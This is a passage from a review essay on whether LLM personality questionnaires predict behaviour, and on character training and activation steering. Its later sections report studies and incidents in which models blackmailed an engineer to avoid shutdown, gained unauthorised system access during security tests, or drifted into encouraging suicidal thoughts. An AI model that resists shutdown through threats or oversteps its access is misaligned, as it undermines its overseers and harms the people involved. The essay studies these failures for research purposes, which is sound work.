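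The sycophancy result was not entirely consistent across three versions of the agreeable persona, with coefficients ranging from −0.05 to 0.32 and at least one statistically significant. It is also debatable whether an agreeable assistant should change its mind about a moral dilemma. A developer might welcome a model that became kinder without becoming more sycophantic, but this task could not show whether it had become kinder.

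### Questionnaires against realistic replies

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, used realistic messages, which are much closer than card games to what users do with a chatbot. They gave eight open models two questionnaires on the Big Five (44 and 10 items) and two on Schwartz's ten basic values, such as benevolence, power and hedonism (40 and 21 items). They then compared the resulting profiles with the probabilities that the same models gave to replies in the Value Portrait dataset.

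Value Portrait contains 104 real messages, some from chatbot conversations and others from Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. Each has five possible replies, for a total of 520 message-reply pairs. The 681 participants filled in short questionnaires and rated how closely each reply resembled their own thinking. A reply received the tag "agreeableness", for example, if people's ratings of it had a correlation of at least 0.30 with their agreeableness scores.

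A model's score for a trait depends on how likely it is to write the replies with that tag:

score = average over messages of (average log-probability of the tagged replies to that message)

The probability of a whole reply is tiny, because it is the product of the probabilities of all its pieces. Researchers therefore add up the logarithms of those probabilities. The total is negative, and a total closer to zero means a more likely reply. Here is an invented example:

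| Trait | Message | Log-probabilities of tagged replies | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | A | −40 | −40 |
| Agreeableness | B | −50 and −60 | −55 |
| Conscientiousness | A | −46 | −46 |
| Conscientiousness | C | −58 | −58 |

The agreeableness score is the average of −40 and −55, which is −47.5. The conscientiousness score is −52, so agreeableness ranks higher for this model. Averaging within each message first keeps message B from counting twice just because it has two agreeable replies.

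Song and colleagues compared the order in which each method ranked the traits or values. These are the average rank correlations for the eight models:

| Comparison | Values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Longer questionnaire with shorter questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Longer questionnaire with replies | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Shorter questionnaire with replies | 0.28 | 0.11 |

The questionnaires agreed with each other much better than they agreed with the replies. The figures for individual models are unstable because each is based on ranking only five traits. Qwen3-235B, the exception in *The Personality Illusion*, reached 0.90 when the researchers compared its replies with the 44-item questionnaire, but 0.05 with the 10-item one.

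In people, questionnaire profiles do predict which Value Portrait replies they identify with. Song and colleagues checked this because the two instruments might measure different things, which would leave no reason to expect them to agree. Returning to their human data, they used four-fifths of the participants to work out which replies went with which traits, then tested whether the questionnaire profiles of the remaining fifth predicted their choices.

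The comparison between people and models is still not quite even, because people rated the replies while the models assigned probabilities to them. A probability also depends on a reply's length and on how ordinary its wording is. Adjusting for length did not remove the gap, but wording may still contribute to it. In all eight models, power ranked higher and hedonism lower in the replies than in the 40-item questionnaire, and a shift this consistent could come from how the replies are written.

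### Recognising what an item measures

The consistency of a model's answers is puzzling if they do not reflect a steady disposition. On the 44-item Big Five questionnaire, the trait an item measured accounted for 49% of the variation in a model's item scores, compared with about 9% expected if the items were shuffled at random. The same models' reply probabilities grouped by trait no more strongly than chance, but people's ratings of the replies grouped weakly by value.

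Song and colleagues suspected that the models could tell what each questionnaire item measured. "I see myself as someone who has a forgiving nature" is fairly obviously about agreeableness, whereas the link is much harder to see in a reply about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend, even if agreeable people tend to like that reply. The researchers showed seven of the models each item with a definition of each trait or value and asked whether they matched. They scored the answers with F1, which is 1 when a model finds every true match without a false alarm. Scores averaged between 0.69 and 0.83 for the four questionnaires and 0.09 for the replies in Value Portrait. Larger models were better at recognising what the questionnaire items measured, but no better with the replies.

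A model that recognises six agreeableness items can give all six the same flattering rating, whatever it does in conversation. To test this explanation, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires to make their purpose less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation that depended on the trait dropped from 49% to 24%, with a drop in every model. On the values questionnaire, it dropped from 53% to 43%, but only five of the eight models showed a drop, which could be chance.

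Recognition therefore seems to explain a good part of the consistency, at least for the Big Five. It may not explain all of the drop, since a rewritten item can also measure the trait less well. For example, many talkative people stop talking when everyone else does. The 24% is well above chance, but the models could still recognise many of the rewritten items.

Instruction tuning seems to strengthen the effect. In all four pairs of base and tuned models tested, tuning made answers to the original values questionnaire more consistent, but it made no difference on average when the items were disguised. This suggests another explanation for the steadier self-reports in *The Personality Illusion*. Tuning may have taught the models to answer similar questions alike.

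Song and colleagues found a similar split between questionnaire answers and reply probabilities when they told models to answer as, say, a person over 80 or someone on the political right. The questionnaire answers mostly moved in the direction in which those groups differ in the European Social Survey, but the shifts were more than three times as large as the real differences. The reply probabilities moved too, but overall their direction was unrelated to the human pattern.

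### A questionnaire made for models

All these questionnaires were written for people, so models' self-descriptions might be more accurate in other terms. Contreras tested this with the questionnaire based on models' own behaviour, which asks about habits such as adding disclaimers and refusing harmless requests. The 25 models, from 17 developers, answered each item 30 times, and all five factors had a Cronbach's alpha of at least 0.93.

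To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 ordinary user requests and collected five replies to each from all 25 models, 2,500 replies in total. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies, and three AI models rated all of them. The table shows the correlations across models.

| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and AI ratings | Human and AI ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
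| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (withholds its own judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (cautious, refuses unclear requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (original, opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity (disclaimers, preambles, offers of more) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The human ratings were noisy, but a strong link would still have shown up. Given how well the raters agreed, a perfect self-description would have correlated with their ratings at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the factor. Guardedness is an especially good test because people and AI raters agreed most about it. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

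Verbosity is a partial exception. The correlation between self-report and behaviour was 0.40, or 0.71 after correcting for noise, but with only 25 models the true figure could be zero. Self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote. If the link is real, self-reports may partly reflect how much unrequested material a model adds, but not how long its replies are.

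The questionnaire included both rating items and short scenarios with four possible responses, written to cover the same habits. The two kinds of item ranked the models in unrelated orders, with an average correlation of −0.07. Since the scores did not carry over from one kind of question to the other, they are unlikely to predict how the models behave in conversation.

### What AI raters can miss

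Human ratings are slow and expensive, so many studies use a language model to rate other models' replies, but this can mislead. For responsiveness, self-report correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings and only 0.18 with the human ratings of the same models. A researcher who had used only AI raters would have concluded that self-report predicts responsiveness. The difference between the two correlations was only just statistically significant, and it was one of several that Contreras could have tested.

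This pattern remained after Contreras accounted for the length, formatting and enthusiasm of the replies. AI raters and the models they rate may share an idea of what a good assistant sounds like that people only partly share. Using several AI raters would not expose the problem if they all share that idea. When rating verbosity, the AI raters relied heavily on length. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

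AI raters are safer to rely on when their task is narrow. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) used one to identify which of two specified actions a piece of advice recommended, and its answers matched their own labels in all 100 cases they checked.

### Advice, reference letters and housing

In that study, Taubenfeld and colleagues came closer than most researchers to asking models about the same behaviour they observed. They took questionnaire items on empathy, emotional control, assertiveness and impulsiveness and turned them into statements about the advice a model gives. From these they made 2,262 scenarios, each with one action that fitted the statement and one that went against it. In one scenario, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people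 who judged it recommended waiting, but Grok 4 recommended booking.

To compare the models' self-reports with their recommendations, the researchers used only scenarios on which people disagreed, because an obviously right answer could hide a model's tendencies. All 25 models rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time. The two midpoints may not be equivalent, since a rating of 3 out of 7 does not correspond to any particular share of decisions. But the self-reports also poorly predicted which models would be more impulsive than others, a comparison that does not depend on the midpoints.

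Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *ActTraitBench*, took more care than most to check their tasks on people first. They kept only 11 scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores, at between 0.21 and 0.54. In each one, the model chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give someone, and then explains its choice. GPT-5.4 converts the answer into a trait score from 1 to 5, which the researchers adjust to fit the human distribution. For each run they then calculate:

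gap = average over the five traits of (self-report − behaviour)²

GLM-5's self-rating for neuroticism, for example, was 1.08, but its behaviour scored 3.39, a difference of −2.31. Its differences on the other four traits were 0.74, 0.94, 1.21 and 0.70. The mean of the five squared differences is 1.74, close to the published figure of 1.79, which is the average of three runs. Neuroticism accounts for about three-fifths of the 1.74. The human figure was 0.45.

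In the Qwen3 family, the gap between self-description and behaviour grew with model size, from 0.19 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.23, 0.85 and finally 1.54 at 235 billion. The smallest model's gap was low because it mostly scored near the middle of the scale on both measures. The larger models described themselves more flatteringly, which left more room for their behaviour to differ. These comparisons of absolute scores assume that the scenarios work in models as they do in people, which Yang and colleagues acknowledge may be wrong.

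The mismatch is most worrying where a developer might use a questionnaire as a safety check. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and moral values. They then asked the models to write reference letters for men and women, recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users, and advise on moral dilemmas. The correlations between test scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best. For sexism and racism they were negative, so models with better test scores tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but used many words about warmth in letters for women, which can hurt female applicants.

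Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. The tests correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models that scored higher for sexism also scored higher for racism, with a correlation of 0.47. Serapio-García and colleagues relied on this kind of evidence when they checked agreeableness against a questionnaire on aggression. These tests would have passed the same kind of check, even though they were misleading about how the models behaved.

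### Prompted traits that do change behaviour

Defenders of personality tests can point to experiments in which traits had clear effects. Fitz, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models*, gave five models the adjective prompts that Serapio-García and colleagues had used to change the tone of social media posts. Models described as low in conscientiousness did worse on tests of general knowledge, truthfulness, ethics and resistance to sycophancy. GPT-4.1 scored lower on both knowledge and safety, while some others kept their knowledge scores but changed on safety.

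In *Interpolative Decoding* (2025), a model decided how much of $100 to share with an anonymous coworker while the researchers gradually raised or lowered one personality trait. The model shared more at higher levels of honesty-humility, a trait from a six-factor alternative to the Big Five. The traits tested ranked in the same order of influence as in studies of people.

These results show that personas can affect behaviour, so *The Personality Illusion* is too pessimistic if read as saying they never do. The results probably differ because some persona instructions bear more directly on the task than others. The prompt for low conscientiousness describes the model as "extremely careless" and "extremely lazy", which is close to telling it to get answers wrong. An agreeable persona gives the model much less guidance on how to respond to a moral dilemma.

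But the instruction caused the behaviour, as it did when models played heroes and psychopaths in PsychoBench, so these experiments do not show that a model's score without such an instruction predicts its behaviour. A developer who changes a prompt can read the resulting replies directly.

Self-description and behaviour also change by different amounts when a model is assigned a persona. In *ActTraitBench*, 12 of 14 models followed the persona more closely in the questionnaire than in their decisions. Yang and colleagues reduced the general gap between self-description and behaviour by 21% on average by making models name their traits, work out which ones mattered in the situation and plan a consistent action. In a comparison on seven models, reminding the model of its persona reduced the gap about four-fifths as much as the full method.

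### Asking about the behaviour itself

The best defence of self-report is that researchers have asked models the wrong questions. Psychologists predict people's actions much better by asking what they intend to do in a specific situation than by asking about broad traits. Kocielnik and colleagues, including the researchers who wrote *The Personality Illusion*, tested this approach on 11 models with the same four kinds of task. Before the card game, for instance, a model rated the statement "I intend to flip cards carefully".

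When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty was 0.40, which is within the usual range for people. For the Big Five, the correlation was no higher than 0.07 under the same conditions. This suggests that the earlier failure was at least partly due to using the Big Five.

The researchers then put the questions in one conversation and the task in another.

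| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Social bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

For sycophancy, the link disappeared. The models described themselves similarly in both settings, but their behaviour changed, because a model that has just answered questions about a way of acting tends to act that way. For social bias, a link remained but was negative: models that expressed a stronger intention to avoid stereotypes showed more of them. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a positive link overall. For Qwen3-235B, which had looked promising in *The Personality Illusion*, the link fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Personas made self-descriptions more consistent between conversations but did not restore the link for any model that had lost it.

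Results from separate conversations are the relevant ones for developers, since users don't begin by giving the assistant a questionnaire. The honesty result is still encouraging because it suggests that narrow questions can pick up something that persists across conversations, although a few models account for most of the effect.

### Small samples and larger models

Self-report can also be defended on the grounds that twenty-five models is a small sample, and that models from the same company are not independent of one another. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. These studies therefore cannot rule out a moderate link between self-description and behaviour for any single trait. The argument against self-report rests instead on how many studies, using different tests and tasks, found little link.

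The best models may be better at predicting their own behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this on 12 model configurations, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning. They asked each model how often it would do certain things, such as abandon a correct answer when a user objected, rather than giving it a personality test. They then compared its estimates with what it did in nine evaluations.

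The correlation between models' self-descriptions and their behaviour was 0.04. It rose to 0.24 when the models saw the exact questions from the evaluation. But each model's answers about how "capable AI agents in general" would behave predicted its own behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and other models' self-descriptions predicted it better still, at 0.35. The leading models were better at predicting how AI assistants behave, but no better at identifying their own habits.

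Given this comparison, the occasional positive result may reflect only what a model knows about assistants in general. For example, a model may correctly predict that it will add disclaimers because it knows that assistants do, which doesn't help a developer choose between two assistants. In several of the evaluations the models did differ from one another, so accurate self-descriptions would have differed too.

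Self-knowledge seems possible in principle. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) describes research in which models trained to behave in a particular way could describe that behaviour without being trained to do so. Its own experiments suggest that this awareness is specific to the area of training. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of the models' own behaviour, the models predicted that behaviour better. However, the training also changed the behaviour, so the models were partly describing how they had behaved before it.

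### The result that would settle it

A decisive study would repeat the tutoring company's check on at least 50 models, with people rating conversations without seeing the test scores. Using 50 differently trained versions of one assistant would be closer to the problem a developer faces. The researchers would have to give the questionnaire in separate conversations from the rated ones, which should be several messages long. They would also need to run the procedure on human participants, to show that the ratings can detect a trait when there is one.

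The questionnaire would pass if its scores correlated with the ratings at around 0.4, roughly the correlation between people's self-ratings of openness and a peer's ratings of them. Each version's scores would also have to predict its behaviour better than the other versions' scores did, and better than answers to the same questions about AI assistants in general. For practical use, the questionnaire should also predict behaviour better than a method that takes less work, such as rating ten sample conversations.

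Showing that self-description doesn't predict behaviour would take more data, because ruling out a correlation as small as 0.2 with any confidence requires around 200 versions. If there were still no link, and the ratings were reliable and the procedure had worked on people, it would be hard to blame the tasks or the sample. The average correlation Contreras found already has an upper limit of 0.18, but it comes from 25 models and single replies to 20 requests.

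## Whether training can give a model a stable character

Developers can try to shape an assistant's behaviour directly, without relying on questionnaires. To be useful, a trained character must show in ordinary replies without a reminder in the prompt, last through a long conversation, and carry over to situations its training didn't cover. Persona prompts are a weak way to achieve this, partly because they often change how a model describes itself more than how it behaves. The alternatives are to train the model further or to adjust the activity inside its network.

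### Training on dialogue that expresses a trait

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *BIG5-CHAT*, object that a prompt like "You are the life of the party" makes no sense for a system that never goes to parties. Researchers also tend to take such prompts from the same questionnaires they then use to test the model. Li and colleagues wanted models to learn instead from how people with a given trait write.

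They started with 846,304 Facebook posts and the Big Five scores of the people who wrote them. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B on these posts, one for each trait, so that each copy could write like someone high or low on that trait. These "experts" then helped another model to write dialogue. Before a language model assigns probabilities to the possible next words, it gives each word a raw score, and Li and colleagues combined the scores from the two models:

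combined score = base model's score + γ × expert's score

As an invented example, suppose the base model scores "fine" at 2.5 and "great" at 2.0, while the extraversion expert scores them at 1.0 and 3.0. With γ at 0.5, the combined scores are 3.0 for "fine" and 3.5 for "great", so the more enthusiastic word now ranks higher. The researchers took 10,000 social situations from an existing collection and generated a high and a low reply for each trait in each situation, producing 100,000 short dialogues.

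They then trained two Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to reproduce the wanted replies. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs of replies, making the wanted one more likely relative to the other. To train high openness with DPO, for example, they used the low-openness reply as the unwanted one.

Training added little to what a prompt could do. With a plain instruction, the larger model averaged 5.0 on the Big Five Inventory when told to show a high level of a trait and 1.6 when told to show a low level. After supervised fine-tuning, it averaged 5.0 and 1.3. The trained models' prompts still named the trait and its level during the test, so the result shows that training made them slightly better at following an instruction to have a trait, but not that they would show the trait without one.

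Li and colleagues also tested whether a classifier could recognise the intended trait level in written posts. It did so for 80% of the posts by their experts and 59% of those by GPT-4o mini, while guessing would give about 50%. But the experts had an advantage, because the classifier had learned from the same collection of Facebook posts as they had.

### Character training from a written description

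AI companies usually begin with a description of the character they want. Anthropic says on its *Alignment* page that its alignment team works to develop and implement the "ideal persona" for Claude. It sets out how Claude should behave, and why, in a document it calls a constitution. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Character Training* that Anthropic aims for traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness but has not published its full method. They therefore built an open version that others could examine.

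The researchers first wrote about ten first-person statements for each of 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one. In one statement, the humorous character says it is comfortable joking about its own imperfections. GLM 4.5 Air used the statements to answer a set of prompts in character, while the model being trained answered the same prompts without the statements. The researchers then used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train that model to prefer the in-character answers to its own.

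In the last stage, which the researchers call introspection, the model wrote more training data. It wrote texts such as a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, and held conversations in which it played both sides. These 12,000 texts were meant to fill in details of the character that the original statements had left out. The researchers applied the whole procedure to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

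To measure the effect, they had models choose between traits instead of answering questionnaires. They gave a model two trait words from a list of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without revealing its choice. The model then answered a real user's message, and a judge model decided which trait the answer showed. They used 25,000 such choices to give each trait an Elo score, a chess-style rating that shows how often it won. Before training, the three models' rankings of the traits had an average correlation of 0.44. After training on the loving character, it was 0.87, so the same short description had given three different models similar preferences.

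The researchers also tried to break the characters by telling the models to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. Models that were given a character only through a prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant, while trained models kept their character better. In another test, the original model wrote a first reply in its usual style, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked for more. The researchers then used a classifier to identify the character from the continuation. Its F1 score was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only to imitate GLM's answers, and between 0.86 and 0.95 for models that had also gone through introspection.

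These tests support the third premise of the argument, that developers can change how a model behaves, more strongly than a questionnaire could. The trained models had no instruction to act in character in either test, and in one they were told not to. But no conversation was longer than two turns, and all the trained models were small. GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the in-character answers and later judged which traits the models showed, so it may have judged replies to be loving because they resembled its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk of circularity and recommend human raters.

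### Finding a trait inside the network

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Anthropic's 2025 work on "persona vectors", by Runjin Chen and colleagues, treats a trait as a direction in these numbers. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to find one. The researcher describes a trait in ordinary words, collects replies that show it and replies that don't, and subtracts the average activations of one group from those of the other:

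trait direction = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

If both groups answer the same questions, most of what they have in common, such as topic and grammar, cancels out. The researcher can then add the direction back while the model writes, with a chosen strength α:

new activations = old activations + α × trait direction

A positive α strengthens the trait and a negative one suppresses it. Real models have thousands of activations in each layer, but an invented example with three shows the arithmetic:

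| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over warm replies | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Average over cold replies | 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Warmth direction | 1.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Activations during a new reply | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| The same activations with α = 0.5 | 1.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Developers can also use the direction just to monitor a model, by checking how far its activations point that way during a conversation or further training. The textbook describes later work that found ten directions, one for each end of the Big Five traits, and combined them to control several traits at once.

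This method, called activation steering, needs no retraining, but its strength is hard to set correctly. In Maiya and colleagues' comparison, a model steered to be sarcastic answered a question about vaccines in capital letters, with a long string of words joined by hyphens. When prompted to break character, steered versions of Llama and Gemma stayed in character fairly well, but steered Qwen did so poorly. The judge model rated character-trained replies more coherent than steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons, depending on the model. Maiya and colleagues also cite Chen and colleagues' finding that general ability tends to fall as steering gets stronger.

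Emotions may give developers another way to influence a model. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of their work, reports that there were 171 of these representations, including curiosity, frustration and desperation, and that they affected what the model wrote. It argues that they differ from human emotions, which also reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions. That is a good objection to calling them emotions, but a developer who wants a calmer assistant mainly needs to know that the representations affect its output.

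### Drift away from the assistant

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) examined how firmly three open models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) stay in the assistant role. They had each model play 275 roles, such as consultant, bard and ghost, and answer the same 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They then averaged the activations for each role and looked for the main way the roles differed.

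In all three models, the roles differed most in how closely they resembled the ordinary assistant. Consultants and reviewers resembled it most, and ghosts and bards least. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis the same way one finds a trait direction, by subtracting the average activations for the roles from the average for the assistant. Steering the models away from the assistant made them more likely to claim a human name and history. For example, Qwen, told to act as an economist, wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

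The researchers also tested whether ordinary conversation could have a similar effect. More capable models played the users in 100 conversations on each of four topics, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The models being tested stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with coding or writing, but moved away from it in discussions of AI consciousness and in therapy-like conversations. One trigger was a user disclosing something emotionally painful.

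The trained character seems least stable in the conversations where empathy matters most, which is a problem for anyone who wants an empathetic assistant. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B moved steadily away from the assistant character and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

But a change in activations is not always harmful. When Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role and then a harmful request, its distance from the assistant correlated only moderately with how often it complied. Across the three models, the correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful replies.

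The term "drift" may also be slightly misleading. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. The model may be responding to the latest message more than gradually losing its character. If so, returning to practical matters might restore the assistant character, though earlier turns also influence what the user writes next.

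Lu and colleagues tried to keep the models in character with a method they call activation capping. When the activations fall below a chosen minimum on the Assistant Axis, the method adds just enough of the assistant direction to bring them back up to that minimum. If the minimum is 5, for example, it raises activations at 3 by 2 and leaves those at 7 unchanged.

In Qwen and Llama, this reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that tried to get the model to adopt a harmful persona. Scores on tests of knowledge, maths, instruction following and emotional intelligence barely changed. But the researchers chose the settings that did best on these same tests, so the results may be somewhat optimistic. The prompts had originally worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so at least a quarter would still have worked with the cap in place.

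### Costs to knowledge, honesty and safety

A change of character can affect much more than tone. Fitz and colleagues' prompts for low conscientiousness cut safety scores by 20 to 40 percentage points. Combining low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism cut GPT-4.1's score on a test of everyday moral judgement by 26 points, but its general knowledge score by less than 3. Oddly, low conscientiousness alone reduced its knowledge score much more. The exact figures may not be reliable, because Fitz and colleagues used only one style of prompt and warn that small changes of wording can cause large swings.

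Their finding about extraversion matters more for engaging assistants, because developers are unlikely to ask for a careless one. Prompts for high extraversion hardly changed general knowledge, but they lowered accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests for common false beliefs, by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3.

Li and colleagues' results, which include trained models, support the same conclusion. Their 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 58.6% on TruthfulQA when they gave it no personality.

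| How the researchers set the trait | High extraversion | Low extraversion |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.5% | 56.7% |
| DPO | 46.0% | 65.3% |

The outgoing version did worse under every method, but how much worse depended heavily on the method. The same was true of neuroticism. Averaged over five areas of reasoning, the highly neurotic model scored 58.7% after supervised fine-tuning and 36.9% after DPO. Li and colleagues point out that anxious people also tend to do worse on reasoning tasks. But a model could produce that pattern by imitating a flustered person, so the pattern doesn't show that anything like anxiety interferes with the model's reasoning.

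Some changes seem to come from training itself, regardless of which trait is trained. In Li and colleagues' experiments, supervised fine-tuning raised commonsense scores from 53.7% to at least 73% for every trait at both levels. A developer who tested only the agreeable version might wrongly credit agreeableness for the improvement.

Maiya and colleagues report that character training did not reduce general ability except in the malicious character, whose description told it to mislead people. However, their figures show that Qwen's TruthfulQA score fell from 54.7% to 47.4% with the loving character, a drop too large to be chance. Warmth may not be the cause, because the score fell almost as far, to 47.9%, with a character trained to tell hard truths. Qwen's score on another test, Winogrande, rose by about ten points with both characters, and Gemma's TruthfulQA score rose slightly. Developers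 therefore have to check each combination of model and character.

Not every personality prompt has such effects. In *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025) assigned Myers–Briggs types to models and saw little change on standard benchmarks. This may be because type descriptions do not include instructions to be "extremely careless".

### Carrying a character into new situations

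Developers can't train a model on every situation it will meet, so a trained character is of limited use unless it generalises. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most encouraging evidence so far that it can. They studied fictional dilemmas in which Claude could do something seriously wrong to achieve its goals, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

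The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced its rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also explained the assistant's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%.

They then tried training data that was quite unlike the test. A user faced an ethical dilemma, and Claude gave thoughtful advice in line with its constitution. Although these examples never put the model in a dilemma of its own, its misconduct on the test fell almost to zero. The advice data matched the best results from the test-like dilemmas with about one twenty-eighth as much text, and the resulting model also did better in a broader automated assessment. The quality of the advice was crucial. When Claude did not revise the answers to fit the constitution more closely, the misconduct rate was 19%.

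In another approach, researchers trained a base model on documents instead of conversations, using texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. They then taught it to chat in the usual way. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good results on tasks.

Training seemed to have only partly instilled the character. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. Claude Opus 4.5, a later model, still answered somewhat differently when asked what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think. The model seemed to have learned about a character called Claude without always treating that character as itself.

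Other work from Anthropic is less encouraging. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His judgement is worth taking seriously because he also worked on the Assistant Axis and the study of emotion concepts. However, it is a general assessment, not the result of a single experiment that others could check.

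Recent incidents support his concern. In the summer of 2026, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The models were running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, but a stable character should not depend on them. Kutasov and colleagues reported in May that Anthropic was using their methods in every production model from Opus 4.5 onwards, so these models had presumably received at least some of this training.

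The two assessments are compatible. Lindsey argues that much training does not carry over to new situations, and Kutasov and colleagues, who showed that some of it carries over surprisingly far, also found that narrow training generalises badly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had learned from dilemmas like those in their test and almost never resorted to blackmail in it, but it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. Developers can't yet tell in advance which training will carry over, so they need tests that differ greatly from the training data.

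*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Yueh-Han, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) gives further grounds for hope. In this study, AI agents searched for training methods to reduce ten known failures, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in multi-turn conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

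All of this evidence concerns misconduct, which is easier to define than warmth or patience. A model that reliably refuses to blackmail anyone may still become impatient with a confused student. The best evidence on such traits is still Maiya and colleagues' two-turn test on small models.

### Whether psychology did any of the work

The strong version of the argument for psychological analysis is that developers need it, so it matters whether these methods relied on it. *BIG5-CHAT* relied on it, since the Big Five scores determined which posts each expert learned from. But of these methods, it has the least evidence of a lasting character, and it barely improved on a one-line instruction.

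Maiya and colleagues call the use of human psychometrics on models "problematic", and their character training relied on constitutions that describe the wanted behaviour in everyday sentences. They measured the results with about 150 trait words, a method similar to that of early personality researchers, who collected adjectives from the dictionary. But understanding a word like "supportive" takes no psychological training, and the researchers never had to group the words into five factors or give the model a questionnaire.

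Lu and colleagues found the main dimension in the models' activations and did not start from the Big Five either. The dimension was resemblance to an assistant, and psychological terms were useful afterwards for describing it. When the researchers pushed two base models towards the assistant end, the models described themselves more often with words like "friendly" and "kind", which the researchers grouped under agreeableness. Yueh-Han and colleagues' agents worked from benchmarks for particular failures, without a personality profile.

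The best case for psychology comes from Anthropic's work on emotions and stories. *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of a study by Sofroniew and colleagues, suggests that models may develop internal machinery that emulates parts of human psychology because training pushes them to act as a human-like character. If so, psychologists' concepts could help developers decide what to look for inside a model and what to teach it.

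Kutasov and colleagues tried something close to this. They generated about 12,000 stories in which an AI showed good "mental health" by setting boundaries, managing self-criticism and staying calm in difficult conversations. The stories described the character's thoughts and feelings as well as its actions. Adding them to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, although many of the stories were about ordinary conversations and none targeted blackmail.

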